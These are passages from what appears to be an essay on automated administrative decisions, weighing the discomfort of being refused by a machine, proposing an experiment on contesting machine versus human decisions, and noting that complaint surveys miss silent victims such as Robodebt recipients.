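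Feeling like an object is also unpleasant whether or not anyone has been wronged. In the hypothetical office where the agent prevents 60 wrong refusals, about 1,000 people a year might feel that way because a machine refused them. A fair comparison has to include their discomfort. It would be strange to conclude that it outweighs 60 lost incomes, but it might well outweigh the cost of a telephone line.

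None of these studies directly compares questioning the person who made a decision with questioning someone who did not make it. An experiment could do this by letting participants earn a small sum and then taking it away. Some participants could question the person who decided to take the money, while others could question someone able to examine and reverse a machine's decision to take it. The researchers could make both people equally well informed and vary whether the decision was correct. They could also record how many participants asked anything, which can't be learned from ratings of an imaginary case.

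A survey of complaints would leave out people like the Robodebt recipients who asked for nothing and paid because they assumed the government must be right.
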